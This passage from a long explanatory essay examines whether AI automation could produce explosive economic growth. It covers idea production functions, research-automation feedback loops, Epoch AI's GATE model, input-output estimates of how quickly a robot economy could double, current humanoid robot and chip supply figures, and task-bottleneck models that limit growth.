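| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous; close to one |
| Faster productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes; on trend, singularity in about 100 years |
| Capital rising faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Yes; on trend, singularity in more than 100 years |
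| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | No |

The fourth sign is consistent with the earlier result that the capital-output ratio has to fall, because Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality. A computer that is twice as fast counts as roughly twice as much capital, so capital measured this way can rise relative to output while its cost falls.

The tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about later dates. The two estimates of a century or more extend past trends in a straight line, whereas growth in Nordhaus's own model hardly changes for decades before it explodes. If machine workers are too expensive to be worth building, the data may show very little until their price falls far enough. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators and warns that even readings consistent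 with a takeoff would not prove that one was coming.

The first test has another weakness. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which ordinary work generates the data that AI needs to take over more tasks. Once people can also accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive, even though the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour need not exceed one along the way. Machines completely replace people in one task after another, while the tasks remain poor substitutes for each other. In such an economy, an elasticity estimated from past data could stay below one until automation was far advanced.

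## Growth when AI also does the research

Most of the models in the previous section hold technology fixed or let it improve at a constant rate. In reality technology improves largely because people do research, and machines that could do any job could do that one too. Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves with a given amount of research effort. The version in *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's growth model, follows one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In slightly different notation it is

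growth of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

A is technology, measured as TFP. R is research effort, meaning the number of researchers or the spending on them, and θ (theta) sets the scale. λ (lambda) is below one if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is above zero if ideas get harder to find, so that each further 1% increase in A takes more research effort than the last.

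With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but ever more slowly. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so

long-run growth of A = r × growth of R, where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research. Increasing research effort by 1% eventually makes technology r% better. If r is one third and research effort grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by 1.33% a year, which gives the familiar 2% growth in output per person when capital has an exponent of one third. This fits Davidson's observation that over the past 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of income per person stayed constant.

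Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research done inside the economy. "Semi" is added because the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, which ultimately depends on population, and the model does not explain population. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. If so, growth should slow during this century as population growth slows. He also cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath's book *Fully Grown* for further reasons to expect a slowdown.

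### When the loop accelerates

If AI can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births. People can spend part of economic output on AI researchers. Their ideas raise output, which pays for more AI researchers. Whether this loop accelerates depends on whether a small improvement leads to a larger one after each pass through the loop.

Suppose technology gets 1% better. Once capital has caught up, output is higher by 1/(1 − c) percent, where c is the exponent on everything that people can accumulate, including machine workers if there are any. If people spend a fixed share of output on AI researchers, and AI does a fraction f of research work, research effort rises by f times that percentage. The extra effort eventually improves technology by r times as much again. The original 1% has therefore led to a further improvement of M percent, where

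M = f × r / (1 − c)

If M is below one, each round adds less than the one before, and the total gain is limited. If M is above one, each round adds more, and growth accelerates without limit.

In the first case, AI does all the research but people still make everything else. With r and c both one third, M is 0.5, so an improvement of 1% leads to further improvements of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, about 2% in all. If the workforce is constant and capital grows as fast as output, output rises each year by 2% of its starting level, so growth is 2% at first, 1% after 50 years and 0.67% after 100. Growth slows because research effort now grows only as fast as output, whereas human research effort was growing by 4% a year. Using ten times as many AI researchers at the start would speed up growth for a while, but it would slow again.

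In the previous section's fully automated economy with land, machines do the production as well, and c is 0.95, so M is 6.7. If AI does the research too, and TFP growth begins at the same 1.33% a year, growth passes 10% after a little over 30 years instead of roughly 50, and 20% after about 50 years instead of more than 140. It passes 30% after about 55 years, and output in the model becomes infinite after about 70.

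Output in these models can become infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 23 years and each later one takes 30% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 77 years. No real economy could do this, and some people reject such models for that reason. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this one could still be informative until physical constraints take over. That seems fair, although we can't tell from the equations at what growth rate those constraints would begin to matter.

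In these equations, growth can become explosive without complete automation. If machines do the same share x of the work in production and in research, and land plays no part, M equals x/(2(1 − x)), which exceeds one when x exceeds two thirds. This result assumes Cobb-Douglas functions for both production and research. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, growth could stay moderate even when x is well above two thirds.

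### The same loop with people in it

Davidson's main historical argument is that this feedback loop has happened before. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. David Roodman, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output going back 12,000 years. In the model, the growth rate rises as a power of output, so a larger economy grows faster.

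The estimates show growth speeding up. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

These dates are weak evidence about the future, because the model has not fitted the past century well. It predicts faster growth than the world has had since 1960, and faster growth in income per person than the frontier has had since 1900. Davidson argues that the loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. AI workers could restore the loop, but the date would depend on when people could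 build them, which can't be predicted from the output of ancient economies.

It is also unclear how much of the earlier acceleration the loop explains, and the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other and found that their levels of technology in 1500 were in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. Chance would produce that order once in 120 times. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the industrial revolution, and growth at that time was faster than Roodman's own model predicts.

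Davidson estimates at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. The experts in the most recent long-range survey he found were far more sceptical. Each was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not prompt them to think about AI.

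A common objection to his argument is that ideas are getting harder to find. The equations already include this effect through β, and it does stop the acceleration when c is low enough, as in the first example above. The objection is weaker under full automation, where output and research effort can grow together.

It is harder to say how much AI would raise research effort in practice. Benjamin Jones (2025), who reviewed Davidson's study, concludes that in any field this depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold the work back. M includes only the first of these, f. If AI designed drugs very quickly but patients still took years to respond, drug research could have a high f and progress little faster than before.

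### Technologies that improve each other

So far technology has been a single quantity, and AI researchers have become no better or cheaper except through the growth of the whole economy. In fact, better chips and better software both make AI researchers cheaper to run. Suppose the effort of AI researchers is the product of three things: the computing power a dollar buys, the efficiency of the software, and the budget. With a constant budget, progress accelerates if

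f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) > 1

Each f is the fraction of research in that field that AI does. The *GATE* paper uses returns of about 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips, with the chip figure taken from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. With these numbers, fully automating software research is enough by itself to bring the sum above 1. If the returns to software were only 0.8, it would not be enough, but also automating 5% of chip research would add 0.26 and bring the sum to 1.06.

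*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors. It combines this technological loop with the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither could alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

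This requirement is much lower than two thirds of all work, which makes automated AI research the most important case to get right. But the six years come from a simulation that extends present trends, and an economy can be over the threshold without accelerating much. The *GATE* paper uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32 for software research by human workers. If AI takes over all of this research on a fixed stock of chips, and software efficiency at first doubles once a year, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take 7.9 years, compared with 10 at a steady pace. With a β of 0.5, the returns would be 0.8, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and ten would take 13.9 years.

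Software efficiency may also reach a limit. The paper's range for that limit is from 50 times to 100 million times the present level. At the low end, the loop would stop before efficiency had doubled a sixth time.

The equations also assume that λ is constant, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually in several rounds. AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of the same model tend to share the same biases.

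Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes on it at the same time. The outcome depends on how fast such tools improve:

- If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, only later.
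- If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers would be much easier to coordinate than people. But hardly anyone has measured how fast parallelization improves. The rate is hard to estimate from past data, because there have seldom been enough human researchers for parallelization to be the main constraint. This weakens any forecast of when the explosion would happen, including the six-year result.

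### How GATE connects computing to growth

GATE, the Epoch AI model behind the 30% figure in Cunningham's compendium, combines several of these pieces in one simulation of the world economy. An imaginary planner allocates each year's output to maximize the value of the typical household's consumption over time. The *GATE* paper describes the following steps.

1. **Investment.** The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, research on chips and research on software. Expanding quickly is expensive. The cost of adding computing capacity rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take about two years to build, and 30% of the hardware wears out each year.
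2. **Computing power.** Research makes chips and software more efficient through two idea production functions, each with an upper limit. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip designs help only when someone buys new chips.
3. **Automated tasks.** The planner uses some of the computing power to train AI systems. Beyond a certain point, every tenfold increase in training makes the same additional share of the economy's tasks automatable, until AI can do them all. If the whole range spans a factor of 100,000, for example, each tenfold increase adds a fifth of all tasks.
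4. **Digital workers.** The rest of the computing power runs the trained systems. Dividing it by what a task requires gives the number of human workers the AI can replace in that task. The hardest tasks need about a billion times as much computing as the easiest.
5. **Output.** Human and digital workers produce goods together with ordinary capital. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so the ones that AI cannot do hold back the total. In the default version, people move freely into those tasks.
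6. **Reinvestment.** The planner puts part of the larger output into the first step again.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average, or roughly 6 to 60% a year, according to the model's announcement. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth of 30% requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected the unautomated tasks to slow growth more.

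The result at 30% describes growth while automation is under way, so it is less strange than it looks. In GATE's production function, unlimited digital workers in 30% of tasks would make output about 2.5 times as large as with no automation, once people had moved to the other tasks and capital had caught up. At 20% growth a year, output would increase that much in five years. To keep growing at that rate, the economy would have to keep automating more tasks.

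Potlogea and Ho also added three assumptions to their model to slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

They trace the result mainly to the fast accumulation of AI labour, as in the previous section's models. It also depends heavily on the assumptions that enough computing power eventually automates every task and that software can replace any worker without a robot or other equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that the second assumption is false for physical work.

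The model's predictions for its first years are already wrong. It predicts worldwide AI investment of about $25 trillion in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Including the uncaptured value of research hardly changes this figure, and also including investors' uncertainty lowers it only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho argue that the world may be investing too little, since full automation could take over much of the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. But they admit that they cannot fully explain the gap and that investors may know something important that the model omits. They also call its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model misses current investment by so much that it is poor evidence about dates, and Epoch AI itself says the model's numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

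The economist Ben Golub, in a favourable review that Epoch AI published, sees the model's fixed elasticity between tasks as a significant limitation. AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable may later replace or supervise them, and Golub thinks allowing for such changes could alter the model's predictions. He also notes that real investors, unlike the model's planner, do not consider all the benefits and harms of AI research.

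GATE leaves out the general research loop. Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, while TFP in the rest of the economy stays constant. Its builders chose this partly because a complete loop tends to produce infinite consumption, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. The omission probably makes growth too slow in the later stages, when AI could also be improving medicines, materials and factories. Models that rely on accumulation alone usually predict that growth levels off after full automation, and the *GATE* paper suggests adding the missing research to test this prediction.

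## How fast an automated economy could physically copy itself

The growth models discussed so far treat capital as a single quantity, measured in dollars, that produces more of itself. Real capital consists of things such as steelworks, power stations and lathes, each of which needs the products of the others. Economists record these needs in input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables list what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

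The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if people consumed nothing and put all output into expansion. The economy reaches that rate when its industries are in the right proportions and all grow equally fast.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose robots do all the work in an economy with only two industries. Steel mills make steel, and factories turn the steel into machines. Both industries need machines, and a tenth of these wear out each year.

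- Producing $1 of steel a year takes $2 of machines.
- Producing $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines and uses up $0.50 of steel.

To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $50 of steel. The machine works use $100 of machines and the steel mills another $100, so the capital stock is $200. Of the $100 of new machines made each year, $20 replace those that wear out, and the other $80 enlarge the stock by 40%. As long as each industry gets half of the new machines, the two stay in proportion and the economy grows by 40% a year, which is its von Neumann growth rate.

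In general, each good has to satisfy

output = amount used up by industries + replacement of worn-out capital + g × amount held as capital

where g is the growth rate. For machines this gives 100 = 0 + 20 + 0.4 × 200. An economy with hundreds of industries has hundreds of such equations, and a computer finds the one set of proportions that satisfies them all at the highest g.

Running the machines for twice as many hours would halve the capital needed, to $100. If machines wear out with age rather than use, growth would be 90%. If people consumed half of the $80 instead of reinvesting it, growth would fall from 40% to 20%.

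### The calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the US tables for 2017 in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). These tables are the most recent detailed set and cover about 400 industries. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, but that technology otherwise stays the same. The full results are in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his essay.

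Each industry in the model has to buy machines to replace its workers. A robot with a $30,000 body works almost around the clock and does the job of about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The computing happens in data centres, where an eight-chip AI server costs $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply. Each server replaces about 130 workers if the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That is about $3,300 per worker, compared with the $19,000 implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, mainly because Binder's server also runs at night, when it does the work of additional people.

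The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds another effect to the ones above it.

| Doubling time in months | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
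| New capital takes time to build and install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns, hence his headline estimate of about one doubling a year. He also writes in his essay that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That matches the first two rows. With the costs and delays in the fourth row, the same economy would take 26 to 28 months to double.

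The result also holds for other rich countries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives rougher estimates for them, with free labour and today's operating hours, ranging from about one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

### Costs, delays and natural resources

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy takes 18 months to double instead of 11 with day-and-night operation, and 25 months instead of 15 at today's hours. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates the slowdown in his own results, although growth would still be explosive.

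Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, capital tied up in a two-year building project produces nothing while output doubles more than twice. The table uses an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month wait corresponds to about a year of building. Binder thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18.

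Poorer metal ores would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. The average copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, copper mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Beyond that size, the remaining copper may be spread so thinly through ordinary rock that extracting it would take at least a hundred times the energy, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

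Energy is a tighter constraint. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Increasing the capital stock fivefold would take more oil than that. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the size of today's, and coal could support a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

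An economy that switched to solar panels with four hours of battery storage, or to nuclear power, would double in about a year and a half at the costs expected for 2030, not counting construction delays. The third row of the table includes a smaller allowance for fuel, so an economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly than the table shows. The solar estimate is probably still too fast, because four hours of storage would not last the night and the calculation leaves out transmission lines and backup plants.

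### Why this is so much faster than 3.3%

In the AK model described earlier, the small economy grew by 3.3% a year once robots did the work. A doubling time of 11 months means growth of about 120% a year.

Reinvestment explains part of the difference. The small economy saved 25% of its output, and saving all of it would have raised growth to 28.3%. The rest comes from its capital-output ratio of 3, which is typical of an economy with many houses, shops and offices. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. These industries produce more output per dollar of capital. In terms of the AK formula with 5% depreciation, this change in the mix of industries lowers the ratio to about 1.6, and operating day and night lowers it to about 1.2.

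With a ratio of 1.2 but an ordinary saving rate of 25%, the formula gives growth of only about 16% a year, or one doubling about every four years. Growth of more than 30% therefore depends on people reinvesting much more than they do now. Binder argues that they would. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. With robots, the returns would be very high, and countries or companies that reinvested less would soon fall behind. If two equal countries could grow at this pace and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. This argument is plausible for rival powers, but it is based on reasoning about their motives rather than on the input-output tables.

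### Getting there from today's economy

One doubling a year is the pace of an economy that already has the right mix of industries. With the wrong mix, growth is slower at first. Suppose the two-industry economy has $160 of its $200 of machines in steel mills and only $40 in machine works. It can make only $40 of machines a year, and half of those replace worn-out ones, so it grows by 10% in the first year. If most of the new machines go to the machine works, growth is about 25% in the second year and reaches 40% in the third.

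Today's economy has too few factories that make machines and too many industries that serve consumers. Binder modelled a shift towards making machines, using a simpler table of 71 industries, and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity production would take about four years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, but it would double again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

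In the early years, physical goods could become more expensive because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery, materials and construction workers. A medical treatment that needs specialised equipment, for example, could cost more. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. If the first doubling takes four years, the second two and each later one a year, output would reach ten times today's level a little over seven years after full automation. Raising living standards that far would take longer if much of the output still went into building more factories, and Binder's own figure is about a decade.

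He measures physical output rather than GDP because the prices needed to convert one into the other would change so much. If machine-made goods became so cheap that they accounted for a tenth of all spending, doubling their quantity would add only about 10% to GDP. Physical output could therefore double every year while GDP grew at well below 30%.

### Three stages and the robot doubling time

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to accelerate in three stages. They describe the work as a rough research note.

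The first stage needs no new robots. AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and advise them, and also plan the work of whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers become twice as productive, that better-run firms triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. This estimate is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. Also, twice as many workers using the same machines would produce less than twice as much.

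In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the new doubling time in two ways:

- US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so it could copy that capital in about two years. Day-and-night operation and better management would shorten this.
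- A $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of manual work a year pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories, and to build them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning shortens it again.

They estimate about one year with both methods, but the adjustments are guesses, and in one place they conclude "a few years". Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

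Binder holds technology fixed, but Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as people build more of them. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months.

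In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything, and their number could double in days or weeks. The evidence for this speed is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals only make more of themselves, and nobody knows whether machines that could also rebuild a modern economy could multiply as quickly.

### Robots in 2026

The bodies of humanoid robots already cost about as much as Binder assumes. The Chinese company Unitree reported that its average price fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, according to Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop*. However, Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots* attributes the drop to smaller and simpler models, not to discounts on the same product. The price of the full-size robot made by Leju, another Chinese company,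 is a better guide. It fell by about a quarter in a year, to 308,000 yuan (about $43,000) in 2025. None of these robots can yet do everything a human worker does, so their six-week payback is still hypothetical.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

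Few of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 do industrial work. Over 60% went into entertainment, education, research and data collection, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. By Counterpoint's count, about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses.

At the third-quarter pace, companies ship about 64,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take a little over seven doublings. Shipments have recently doubled about every six months, and at that rate they would reach 10 million a year in under four years. They would take nearly 15 years if they doubled every two years, which Forethought gives as the doubling time that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars achieved. The faster pace will be hard to sustain unless robots become useful for much more than entertainment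 and research.

### Chips and buyers

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that chip supply would respond slowly to AGI. The engineer expects world capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the engineer expects growth of only 17 to 18% a year over the next two to three years. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and each one takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. Engineers then have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why chips fail, and a single run can take months. These delays are well documented, but the engineer calls the growth figures a guess.

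In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, so people could spend far more on chips without slowing everything else much. But the engineer's objection is about time rather than cost, so it matters more that the model requires few chips. If each server does the work of 130 people, about 10 million AI chips could replace the entire US labour force. AI computing can also grow much faster than factory capacity for a while, as it has in recent years, because chips improve and AI can take a larger share of chip production. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. If a machine worker needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, chip factory capacity could limit growth for years.

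Moll and Imas's condition that the extra output must find buyers also applies here. Binder replies that it would take a long time to satisfy the world's demand for physical goods, and that competing states and companies would keep buying machines in any case. His first point shows that people would want the goods, but those who lost their wages might not be able to pay for them. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables cannot show whether machines will be able to do all the work or whether their owners will reinvest most of the output.

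Binder thinks a few jobs that machines cannot do would make little difference at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so in an economy that doubles every year, AI would have to master that task within about four years to keep growth from slowing.

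## Why tasks that stay slow hold growth down

In Binder's example, the economy could grow twentyfold before the one task in twenty that still needed people held it back. Many economists expect such tasks to limit growth much sooner. For example, a hospital with the same number of nurses can treat only so many patients, however many diagnoses it can make.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this idea with a production function made up of tasks. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's study.) If all tasks are equally important, total output is

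Y = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here y is the amount of a task that people or machines complete, and the average covers all tasks. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Within a single task, machines can fully replace people, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But if σ is below one, no amount of the other tasks can make up for a missing one.

When σ is one half, the equation becomes much simpler:

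1/Y = average of 1/y

### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose an economy has ten tasks and people complete one unit of each every year. Output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y, where y is the amount of each task completed in a year, so it starts at 1. If machines double the amount of nine of the tasks, the average falls to 0.55 and output rises to 1.8. Ten times as much of the nine tasks raises output to 5.3, and a hundred times as much raises it to 9.2. Output can't exceed 10, however much of the nine tasks machines complete, because the tenth task keeps the average from falling below 0.1.

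These figures assume that the people who used to do the nine tasks stop working. If they all moved to the tenth task and did it as well as the people already there, the economy would complete ten units of it, and output would reach 100. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Share of tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3, workers stop | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stop | σ = 0.5, workers move |
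|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Binder's figure of twentyfold growth applies when σ is zero, 95% of tasks become unlimited, and the workers who did those tasks move to the remaining 5%. If they could not move, output would not rise at all.

If output has a ceiling, growth on the way up depends on how high the ceiling is and how long the economy takes to reach it. A tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of 12% a year, and a hundredfold rise is growth of 26%. Over 50 years, the same increases amount to 4.7% and 9.6% a year. Growth could therefore be very fast for decades even if a few tasks always need people, as long as machines take over the rest quickly and displaced workers move into the tasks that remain. Afterwards, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti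 assume is 0.5% a year.

### Free software and free office work

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Charles Jones calculates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an infinite amount of software would make the country only 2% richer.

The simple equation shows why. With an elasticity of one half, each task contributes to 1/Y in proportion to its share of spending. Unlimited software removes software's 2%, so 1/Y falls by 2% and output rises by slightly more than 2%. In general, if tasks that make up a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

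(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti also apply this formula to all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of workers' earnings, or a third of GDP.

| What becomes unlimited | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

If σ were one, either change would make output infinite, so the argument depends heavily on the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower because these estimates also reflect firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and mention that some estimates exceed one.

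Jones has since made the assumption stricter. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour at 19%, treating that labour as half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

Computers provide some direct evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would be spending a growing share of their income on it. But the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

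The software calculation is a poor guide to what AI could do because it holds everything else fixed. The 2% figure is the value of having unlimited amounts of what people now buy as software, and it leaves out any new work that software might become able to do. Free software would include programs that control robots, run warehouses or do the accounts, and those programs would take over tasks outside the original 2%.

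### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimated how far automation had gone by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how many of them machines performed in each decade. By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, on average, machines replaced people in 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

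Jones and Tonetti then divided TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year. The improvement common to machines and people was about −0.1% a year, capital's share was 0.35, and the machines' lead was 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that growth therefore came from machines getting better.

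But better machines would have added little to productivity growth if they had kept doing the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The machines would have become extremely good at work that was no longer scarce, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%.

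This is the best evidence that weak links matter for the whole economy. On these figures, machines took over almost half of all tasks in about 70 years, but growth did not speed up. Jones adds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggests these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down.

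However, the estimates depend on ChatGPT's judgement of what machines could do in 1950. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points, and the main result would largely disappear. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version put the machines' lead at at least 5 points, and the March version lowered this to at least 3.

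### Two simulations of the future

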